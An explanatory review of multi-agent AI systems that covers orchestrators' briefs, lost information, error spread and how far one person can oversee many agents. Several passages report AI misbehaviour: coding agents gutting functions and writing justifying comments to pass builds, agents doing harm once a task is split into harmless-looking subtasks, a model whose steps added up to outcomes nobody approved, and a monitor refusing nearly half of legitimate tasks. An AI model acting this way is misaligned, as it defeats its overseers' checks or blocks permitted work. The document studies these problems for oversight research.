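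These counts are small. The rise from 5 to 15 is probably not due to chance, but the results for limits of two, five and ten steps are too close to tell apart. All the results come from one framework and from models that their developers have since replaced, and newer models may refuse more often at every subtask size. Even with a single brief, the orchestrator let 65 of the 80 tasks through. Subtask size may also matter less than whether the orchestrator ever writes out the whole plan. An orchestrator that wrote out the whole plan before cutting it into two-step pieces might refuse as often as one that wrote a single brief.

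### Mistakes that a brief adds

Orchestrators also add things to briefs that the user never said. A brief is free text, so whether it describes the task correctly depends on the orchestrator's wording rather than on a fixed format that software can check (*SemaClaw*, 2026). The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, require every brief to be self-contained. This is sensible because the subagent can't see the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator then has to supply the background from its own understanding.

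*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how often delegation goes wrong on very simple work. The study gave four models short lists of facts to look up, such as the release years of five books. Each model either searched the web itself or acted as an orchestrator and passed the items to copies of itself that could search. When the orchestrator had to delegate everything, both arrangements got 77% right on average on facts from before the models' training ended. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% right and the orchestrator with subagents got 66%.

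Many of the errors began in the brief. In one case, the user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, GPT-5, didn't recognize the book and told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent gave the song's correct year, 2015. When GPT-5 added to a brief what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books from 2026.

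A subagent can find information that contradicts its brief and still follow the brief. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, the orchestrator, GPT-5, asked a subagent for the year of a film. The subagent's searches turned up the right book three times, but it guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that on as the answer. A single agent also adds wrong details to its searches, but it still has the user's own words in its context window when the results don't fit.

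Many such additions help, so forbidding them would make some briefs worse. In one case the orchestrator added the author's name to a brief, and the subagent found the right book among several possibilities. The billing orchestrator might similarly add that late fees are a percentage of the balance, because they usually are. But if the old code charges a flat fee, the subagent has to decide whether the brief or the code is mistaken, and it can't tell that the orchestrator was guessing.

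### Doubts and failures missing from the report

Stojanovska and colleagues found that information was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator. When a website blocked a page, a single agent saw the error and could try another source. An orchestrator received only the subagent's final answer, so it could send the next subagent to the same blocked site. On items where a site blocked a page, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. These errors didn't occur on the same items in every setup, so the lost information may not explain the whole gap.

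When models were forced to delegate, telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% that GPT-5 achieved alone. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, from 73% to 64%. Sending the orchestrator the complete record of every search would restore the missing detail, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context window with the material that delegation keeps out.

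When a subagent returns an answer without evidence, an orchestrator has trouble telling whether the answer is sound or a guess. In one run, GPT-5 accepted 1913 as the year of a novel from 2026. In another, GPT-OSS replaced a subagent's correct year for a book with a wrong one from memory.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out what more thinking can and can't do about this. They split an orchestrator's risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

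risk = V(H) + e(H)

Here H is all the information the orchestrator has. V(H) is the risk that remains if it makes the best possible use of H, and e(H) is the extra risk from using H badly. Suppose the late-fee subagent reports that all tests passed, but in one of every five such cases the rounding is wrong because no test covers it. If the orchestrator has to accept or reject the work on that report alone, its best choice is to accept, and V(H) is 20%. If it misreads some reports and makes the wrong decision 25% of the time, e(H) is 5%. Thinking longer or asking another agent to review the same reports can remove the 5%, but reducing the 20% requires a new look at the code. The model assumes reports are accurate, so real orchestrators may do worse.

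Two equally short, true reports can leave the orchestrator with different amounts of work. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that has room for eleven of twelve appointments and so needs one outside provider. A specialist can report whether one particular provider is available, which sometimes settles the matter at once, or whether any provider is available, which lets the coordinator know if a record is worth opening. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports to settle as many cases as possible at once can make the remaining cases take an arbitrarily large amount of work to finish. In the billing migration, a report that all invoices match would settle the matter, but if it added that nobody in the sample had paid late, the orchestrator would know where to look next.

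The timing of a subagent's reports matters too. Suppose something goes wrong at a random point in a thirty-step subtask, and the orchestrator must receive a report of it within three steps to save the work. If the subagent reports only at the end, the chance that the report arrives in time is 3/30, or 10%. Feng and colleagues make this argument for letting subagents pause. A paused subagent reports its progress and uncertainties, the change it requests, and the tool outputs that support the request. The design improved task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest competing system. But a subagent that can request a different subgoal also gains some influence over the plan.

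Other designs rely less on subagents to report uncertainty unprompted. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), every finished subtask is marked resolved or unresolved and includes references to the evidence. If a limit cuts the work short, the result also lists any remaining gaps. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that measures a subagent's uncertainty by sampling several of its answers to the same prompt. This can expose a subagent that is guessing, but probably not one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

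Side effects are harder to catch because the subagent may not notice them or think them worth reporting. The late-fee subagent might change a shared setting to get its tests to run. An OS-BLIND agent that ran a malicious script could truthfully report that it had installed an update. Marks and samples wouldn't reveal either problem, because both subagents would have finished their tasks without having any doubts.

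### How errors spread under an orchestrator

Orchestrated systems don't necessarily make more errors overall, because an orchestrator can also catch errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model in which subagents make errors independently and the task fails if any error survives. With ten subagents and a 5% chance of error each, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the orchestrator detects 70% of the errors, each subagent's chance of an error that survives falls to 1.5%, and the task fails with probability 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

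It is doubtful that subagents' results are independent when one orchestrator writes all the briefs. If it puts the same false assumption into ten briefs, for example about late fees, it may get back ten wrong results that agree with one another. Comparing them would then make the orchestrator more confident instead of exposing the mistake.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the overall effect across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with similar computing budgets for each arrangement. They compared single agents with several kinds of multi-agent system. In one kind, an orchestrator directed the subagents and checked their work. In another, independent agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results. The success rates changed as follows, relative to a single agent:

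| Type of task | With an orchestrator | With independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news about it. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while the orchestrator used its budget to create unnecessary subtasks. In the billing migration, agents can compare different groups of invoices separately, but the steps of the switch-over must happen in order.

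Some of these results suggest that an orchestrator does not mainly lose information. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they had already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent ones, but 8.3% with an orchestrator that combined their findings. Logical contradictions also became less common. However, neither measure shows whether the subagents knew what their work was for.

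Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Actual failure rates differed far less, averaging 53.4% for single agents, 53.7% for orchestrated systems and 63.0% for independent agents. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance.

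The equal budgets make the comparison fair but unusual, because commercial orchestrators often use far more tokens than a single agent would. The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 problems each.

Better models won't necessarily stop errors from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to more capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which makes other models more likely to defer. If that also holds between a subagent and its orchestrator, a stronger subagent would make fewer errors, but those errors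 would be harder to catch.

### Telling subagents the purpose

The obvious remedy is to include the user's original request in every brief. *HTN-Orchestrate* partly does this by giving each subtask its own orchestrator, which receives the original task and descriptions of the relevant goals above it.

The OS-BLIND results suggest that giving subagents the user's original instruction would help, though they don't settle by how much. Ding and colleagues compared the original instruction with the list of subtasks, but a subagent would need both, and it might still follow the detailed subtask after reading the user's request. Sonnet had the full instruction when it worked alone and still did harm on 73.0% of the tasks, so sharing the instruction with subagents might at best undo the rise to 92.7% seen when the work was divided.

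The drawback is that subagents then know the long-horizon goal. The argument from short subtasks relied partly on a subagent knowing only its brief, which limits what it can work toward even if its training didn't make it myopic. Suppose the late-fee subagent receives the engineer's full request. It then has two conflicting reasons that it wouldn't have if it knew only about late fees. It has a reason to report the rounding problem, because customers must not receive wrong invoices, and a reason to keep quiet, because billing has to be on the new database by the end of the quarter.

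How much a developer gives up by informing subagents depends on how well narrow briefs hide the goal. Sonnet failed to reconstruct a safe instruction from 43 lists of subtasks, which suggests that narrow briefs do hide something. But Sonnet failed to recover whatever had made it refuse, which is not necessarily the goal. A model could work out the goal and still miss the danger, in which case a narrow brief would keep it from refusing without keeping it ignorant of the plan.

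For ordinary work such as the billing migration, the case for telling subagents the purpose of their task seems stronger than the case for withholding it. Researchers have measured harm from withholding the purpose, while the evidence that it is dangerous to inform a subagent with a short task and few permissions is so far mostly argument. The balance could change for subagents that run for days, control important systems or can contact one another.

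A developer can also pass on part of the purpose. The late-fee brief could explain who relies on the invoices and when to stop and ask, but leave out the deadline and later milestones. This works as long as the subagent can recognise harm without knowing the schedule, which it sometimes can't. For example, deleting the old customer table is routine after the switch-over but would be disastrous if done the day before.

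Another possibility is to keep the subagents narrow and give a checker the full request. Zheng and colleagues' harness already checks the finished product against the user's request. In a version that didn't divide the task, this check raised the score from 0.771 to 0.804, the same gain as dividing the task without the check. But a final check comes too late to prevent a deleted table or a sent invoice, so the checker would have to judge actions before they happen.

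Ding and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, MirrorGuard, which watches the screen and the agent's reasoning at every step. On 50 especially difficult tasks, it cut one small model's harm rate from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 tasks on an ordinary test of computer use. The engineer would probably switch off a monitor that stopped nearly half of her agents' legitimate work.

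## What humans still decide, and how much work they can watch

If the engineer switches off the monitor, she has to watch the agents herself. Hundreds of them can work through the night, but she reads no faster than she did when she wrote every brief. She can't follow everything they do, so she has to choose which decisions to keep making herself.

### Six decisions that can stay with a person

The engineer can set the goal, limit what the agents may do, approve milestones, inspect samples of the work, stop it, and accept or reject the result.

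When she sets the goal, she sees only her own wording. "No wrong invoices" could mean invoices that match the old software or invoices that match the customers' contracts. The two differ wherever the old software has a bug. The orchestrator will settle on one meaning, and she may not learn which until that choice has shaped dozens of briefs.

Limits and permissions cover which databases the agents may change, how much they may spend and which actions need her consent. She sees the list, but not everything the agents could do by combining the items on it. For example, an agent that may edit the tests and also merge any code that passes them can in effect merge any code. Software can enforce limits while she is asleep, which it can't do for a rule that exists only in a prompt. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used both kinds of rule during its port. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun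 in Rust* that his agents kept disrupting one another's work, so he had their instructions forbid certain commands. For tests that could overwhelm the machine, he wanted isolation stronger than a request, so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

At a milestone, the person overseeing the work sees the orchestrator's account of what comes next. She doesn't see the plans it rejected or choices too small to mention, such as a rounding rule. Her approval matters only to the extent that the agents follow the plan. If she samples finished subtasks, she can read a few in full but has to infer the quality of the rest.

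She can stop the agents at any time, but a status page that shows every subtask running normally gives her no reason to. She may also not know what state a sudden stop would leave the work in. If the agents have moved half the customer records and already pointed the invoice code at the new database, stopping could do more damage than waiting another hour.

When the work is finished, she sees a billing system and its test results. A defect that no test covers looks the same to her as correct code, and she can't see what the agents tried. Rejecting the work is also hard by then, because the firm has spent most of the budget and the deadline is close.

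### Where these decisions fall on a scale of autonomy

Researchers have long ranked automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who distinguished ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, named after the role of the user:

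| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and directs the agent |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off switch |

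An engineer who writes all forty briefs is an operator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes this scale and describes the operator as in charge of long-term planning. An engineer who approves milestones is a consultant if she helps shape the plan, or an approver if she only consents to it. If she sets only the goal, she is close to an observer, although she still accepts or rejects the result.

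The scale describes one user and one agent, so it fits an orchestrated system awkwardly. The orchestrator plans the late-fee work and directs the subagent, which puts the orchestrator in the operator's role. The subagent would rate as having very little autonomy because the orchestrator directs it so closely, even if no person has directed anything for a week. A single level also can't describe an engineer who keeps tight control of permissions but leaves every subgoal to the orchestrator. Asking who makes each of the six decisions is more informative.

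*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also lists open questions for each level. One question about approvers is how to keep them from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. One about observers is what happens after someone uses the off switch, which is the problem the engineer faces with her half-moved customer records.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich studied a similar problem with robots. In a 2003 paper on measuring human-robot interaction, they used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Fan-out depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again:

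fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a subagent can work for 25 minutes on one brief, and the engineer needs 5 minutes to check the result and write the next brief. Each subagent then takes up 5 minutes of her time in every 30, so she can keep six subagents busy.

Now suppose an orchestrator works for four hours between milestones and each milestone takes 20 minutes of her time. Her fan-out is (240 + 20)/20, or 13 orchestrators. If each runs 20 subagents, she is nominally in charge of 260 subagents instead of six.

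This number is accurate only if the estimate of neglect time is. Neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, not when the orchestrator next reports. If orchestrators typically make a serious mistake after one hour, the neglect time is 60 minutes and the fan-out falls to (60 + 20)/20, or four. A subagent with the wrong rounding rule is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall, so an engineer with thirteen orchestrators might not notice that she has nine too many, because they would all keep producing code and reports.

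The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between projects. If she needs ten minutes at each milestone to remember where the project stood, the interaction time rises to 30 minutes and the fan-out drops from 13 to 9. Even that is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the orchestrators reach milestones one at a time, and when three reach one at once, two have to wait.

Oskar Groth, the only person at the software company Cindori, ran into a limit on how much agent work he could watch. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), he describes running several coding agents at once, copying information between them and trying to remember which one was changing which code. He then put an orchestrator in charge of each project or area of work, and added another above them that follows up on stalled work and sends him a morning digest of what needs his attention.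 In his diagram of the system, he is left with "taste, direction, money".

Output rose greatly. In five days, 662 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that people or agents can review before they are merged) were merged for one of Groth's products. Had he spent eight hours a day only reviewing them, he would have had less than four minutes for each. He relies on fresh agents to review the changes, and he still calls himself the bottleneck. The orchestrators raised his fan-out mainly by deciding which work he doesn't need to see.

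### The price of reading everything

Review is cheap for a small job. At 5 minutes per subtask and 20 minutes per milestone, the engineer's hours look like this for the billing migration, and for a larger project in which the firm also moves its accounting and customer-support software:

| Project | Review of every subtask | Review of milestones only |
|---|---|---|
| Billing (40 subtasks, 5 milestones) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
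| All three systems (300 subtasks, 12 milestones) | 25 hours | 4 hours |

For billing alone, skipping the subtasks would save her less than two hours, which is too little to justify missing the rounding rule. In the larger project, it would save her 21 hours. Each milestone there covers 25 subtasks, so a 20-minute review allows 48 seconds per subtask.

Even 25 hours over a quarter is only about two hours a week, which a careful firm could spare. But if the agents could write all the code in two days, the project would have to wait for her to finish reading, and she would be under pressure to read less. Five minutes is also optimistic for reviewing a subtask that changes several hundred lines of code.

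Sampling is a compromise. If a share f of the subtasks is faulty and she inspects n of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one fault is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this arithmetic to plan audits of AI developers, and it works equally well for subtasks:

| Share of faulty subtasks | Samples for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
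|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With 45 samples, she would spend 3 hours 45 minutes and probably discover a fault that affects one subtask in twenty. With the milestones, the total is under eight hours instead of 25. But this assumes that she recognises a fault when she reads it, and it works only for faults that recur. If exactly one of the 300 subtasks deletes the wrong table, 45 random samples have a 15% chance of including it. She would do better to read every subtask that the agents can't undo and sample the others at random.

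### How Sumner supervised the port of Bun

Sumner ran about 50 of Claude Code's dynamic workflows over eleven days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. He himself made what he calls the only two big decisions, which were to port everything in one go and to keep the structure of the new code as close as possible to that of the old. Before the agents started, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other. He read over the resulting guide and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

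After that, he mostly monitored. He read outputs, looked for problems and had Claude fix the workflow that caused them instead of correcting the code by hand. He could not have read all the code, because the agents wrote about 1,300 lines per minute at their peak and made 6,502 commits in total. At five minutes per commit, reading them would have taken about 540 hours, or 49 hours a day.

Other instances of Claude did most of the detailed checking. Two of them had to look for errors in each change, without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. Sumner also had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that the port didn't affect, so it could test both the old and new versions.

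Sumner still caught problems through his own reading. When he asked for code that would compile, the agents began replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. A person can notice patterns like these across many changes without reading every one.

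This is the best-documented case of one person directing so many agents, but the account is Sumner's own. He works at Anthropic and used a model the company had not yet released. Anthropic's programme for an event in Japan credits the port to "his team", so other people may have done more of the work than his account suggests. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished writing the code in about two days, so most of the eleven days went into making it work.

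The conditions were also unusually good, because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do and the tests could detect most departures from it. The billing firm's old invoices can serve a similar purpose, but only where they were right.

### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review changes when no single person follows the work as closely as Sumner did. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that target in the tenth month, and by then AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown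 only 1.5 times.

Review changed as follows over the study:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and they either approved the extra work without comment or didn't review it at all.

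He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of merged changes, and bug fixes were no more likely to follow AI-written changes than new features were. Many of the earlier reviews may have contributed little, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss hidden defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools. It also lacks random assignment and doesn't separate work done under an orchestrator from other work with AI.

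Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects at 224 organisations up to June 2026 and identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of other contributors' pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of fleet operators'. In a fixed set of active projects, the rate for fleet operators was about 40%. That rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so volume explains part of the gap.

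By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin and colleagues report that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They point out that the person can do all of this without understanding the work. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

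Nearly all of this evidence is about software, where people can test code they haven't read. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's analysis of agents on its public interface. People who oversee agents that write legal advice or research reports have no comparably large set of tests to rely on.

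### Better judgment or lost knowledge

A person who makes fewer decisions may make them better. The engineer has time to ask what "wrong invoice" means if she spends 20 minutes on each of twelve milestones, but if she had to review two hundred briefs, she might be approving them without reading by the end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the planning decisions and Claude most of the execution decisions. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. On this view, an orchestrator frees experts from details and lets them apply their knowledge to more work.

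*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument for the opposite view, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they learn how a process behaves largely by running it, so the operator has to handle the hardest situations with little recent experience. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have that background.

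Sumner fits this description closely. He wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, without AI. That version began as a port of part of another tool from one language to another, and he cites the experience as his reason for porting all of Bun at once. His judgment about how to direct 64 agents came from doing work that agents now do. Similarly, the billing engineer knows to worry about rounding because she has read invoice code, but her successor may have read only milestone plans.

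Direct evidence that AI use weakens such knowledge is still thin. Bodkin et al. cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which AI use left developers who were learning a new programming library worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, and didn't make them significantly faster on average. Those developers were beginners with the library, not experts supervising a project. Bodkin et al. also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. He et al. followed their developers for 28 months but didn't measure what they understood.

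The two views may both be right at different times. A firm that introduces an orchestrator today still benefits from what its engineers learned by doing the work themselves. The loss would come years later, after those engineers had forgotten the details or left, and good results in the meantime wouldn't rule it out.

Bodkin and colleagues propose detecting the loss earlier through comprehension audits at companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on it until they could. A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. No company has tried such audits yet. The billing firm could do something simpler, such as having the engineer write a few briefs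 herself at every milestone and explain the results to a colleague.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand.

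The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Moving a billing database is probably not a high-risk use, so the engineer couldn't rely on Article 14. Article 14 would cover an orchestrator that screened job applicants, but it doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee or set a minimum time for a decision.

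## Whether approving the plan controls what the agents do

No law tells the billing engineer how closely to watch her agents, so she'll probably read the orchestrator's plan, approve it and let them work. There is a reasonable argument that she still controls the long-term course of the work this way. It assumes that the plan includes every choice with important consequences, that she can tell a good plan from a bad one, that the agents follow the plan and bring any change back to her, and that she can stop the work if it goes wrong, before it does serious harm. If all of this holds, it hardly matters that she didn't write the agents' briefs.

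The argument is strongest when the alternative is reading everything the agents do. The migration takes about 1,200 steps, but its plan fits on a page. A long-range choice such as running both databases for a month would be scattered over many briefs and commands, but the plan puts it in one place. She also sees it before the agents have done any work, when she can change it by editing a sentence. In the OS-BLIND experiments, the orchestrator refused harmful tasks more often when it wrote one brief than when it wrote ten, so some dangers are probably easier to see in the whole task than in its parts. She can later compare the work with the plan.

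### A plan with two problems

Suppose the orchestrator proposes the following:

1. Copy the customer records and payments to the new database, and refresh the copy every Sunday.
2. Rewrite the billing code for the new database.
3. Run both systems every night for a month and compare their invoices.
4. Switch to the new system on the 30th and delete the old database that night.
5. Send the first invoices from the new system on the 1st.

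One harmful consequence is visible in the plan. The firm would delete its old database before sending any real invoices from the new one, so if those invoices were wrong, it could not go back to the old one.

Another problem appears only once the agents are at work. The old code runs a nightly job that calculates late fees and reports long-overdue customers to a debt-collection agency, and the rewritten code does the same. During the month when the two systems are compared, the new one uses a copy of the payments that can be six days old, so it reports some customers who have already paid. The plan doesn't mention the agency, and neither the engineer nor the orchestrator was thinking of it when she approved the plan.

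### What the plan leaves out

Somebody could have found the agency beforehand by asking what else the nightly job does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, calls this kind of preparation co-planning. The developer and the agent work out the goals and requirements together, for example by drafting a plan or starting on part of the solution. But the developers could never be certain how an agent would behave, whatever instructions they gave it. Some resorted to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could watch the agent without risk.

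Dividing the plan more finely wouldn't necessarily help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that an orchestrator keep dividing a task until it can verify the result of every piece. The invoice comparison already meets this standard, because anyone can check whether two invoices match. But the invoices would still match on the nights when the new system reported the wrong customers.

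Requiring the plan to list certain kinds of action would help more. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicit oversight rules for financial transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. If the engineer asks for every deletion and every message that will leave the firm, the orchestrator has to search the old code for outgoing messages instead of guessing what she would consider important, and it would probably find the agency. The list still wouldn't include a bad rounding rule, because rounding an invoice line isn't one of these kinds of action.

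### How well people judge plans

The deletion is visible to the engineer, but she still has to notice it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. An agent running GPT-3.5-turbo planned six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of its initial plans were correct and three had flaws. The 248 online participants were split into four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the plans and whether they could check and correct each action. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

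Among the participants who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones.

These figures make the participants look more gullible than they were, because He and colleagues counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan fell short of the top rating. One such plan, for paying off a credit card, led to the correct result in 78% of cases when the agent worked from it alone, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step, and a tutorial had told participants that the agent could take only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it.

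Allowing people to edit the plans had mixed effects. It improved the currency plan, and the success rate on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that needed no editing, and the average quality of all three correct plans fell. Setting an alarm succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases with the original plan and in 75% to 82% when participants could change it. Across the six tasks, the share of correct outcomes was as follows:

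| | Agent acts alone | Participant checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan left as written | 54% | 53% |
| Participant can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Editing plans also took more mental effort, and participants who edited them had less confidence in the plans.

Checking actions made the most difference in the travel task, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% when the agent acted alone and 22% to 23% when participants checked its actions. Reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented that error or the reports to the debt-collection agency.

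GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and the participants had little at stake. An engineer who knows billing is more likely to question the deletion than someone unfamiliar with the task is to notice two transactions in one step. But a newer model probably makes fewer mistakes and writes better prose, which makes those mistakes harder to notice. He and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. The billing plan would have the same qualities. Using an overseer's approval as a training reward has the same weakness, since a plan can earn approval by looking sensible.

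Revising a plan properly also takes time. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 frequent users of language models revised plans for a multi-agent system, working on four questions with each of two interfaces. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including tutorials and questionnaires. The group was small, but the participants had come specifically to improve plans, while the engineer would have to fit revisions around other work.

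A firm could test how carefully its staff read plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five writing tasks to study ways of making people think harder about an AI's plan. The experimenters planted one error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans and none in the other two. The billing firm could occasionally plant an error in a plan it did not intend to run and see whether the engineer approved it.

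Or it could ask another model to judge the plans. The older evidence for this is discouraging. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for a block-stacking puzzle. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so about 41% of the plans it accepted were invalid. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and may well do better. A better reviewer could catch the deletion, but if the plan leaves out the debt-collection agency, the reviewer would have to read the old code to learn about it.

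### Whether the agents keep to the plan

An agent can have a good plan and still produce the wrong outcome. The agent that He and colleagues studied had a plan with the highest rating in 717 cases, and the outcome was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of the failures came from a wrong detail in an otherwise correct action, and most of the rest came from invalid actions. Newer models probably make far fewer of these errors.

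With more capable agents, the combined result of many competent actions is a bigger worry than individual mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running internal model took steps that could look acceptable individually but led to outcomes nobody would have approved. OpenAI then paused access to the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

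The billing plan shows why the sequence of actions matters even when no agent is trying to evade a control. Refreshing the payments on Sundays and running the nightly job are each harmless alone, and the firm wants overdue accounts reported, so a monitor that approves or blocks single actions has no good reason to block any of these. A monitor that follows the whole sequence could detect that the agents are reporting debtors based on old payment data, but only if it had information about the purpose of the comparison. If it only checked whether the agents were following the plan, it would find no problem, because they are following it.

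Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. The billing firm therefore has reason to keep a record of which outside systems the agents contacted, whatever reasoning they wrote.

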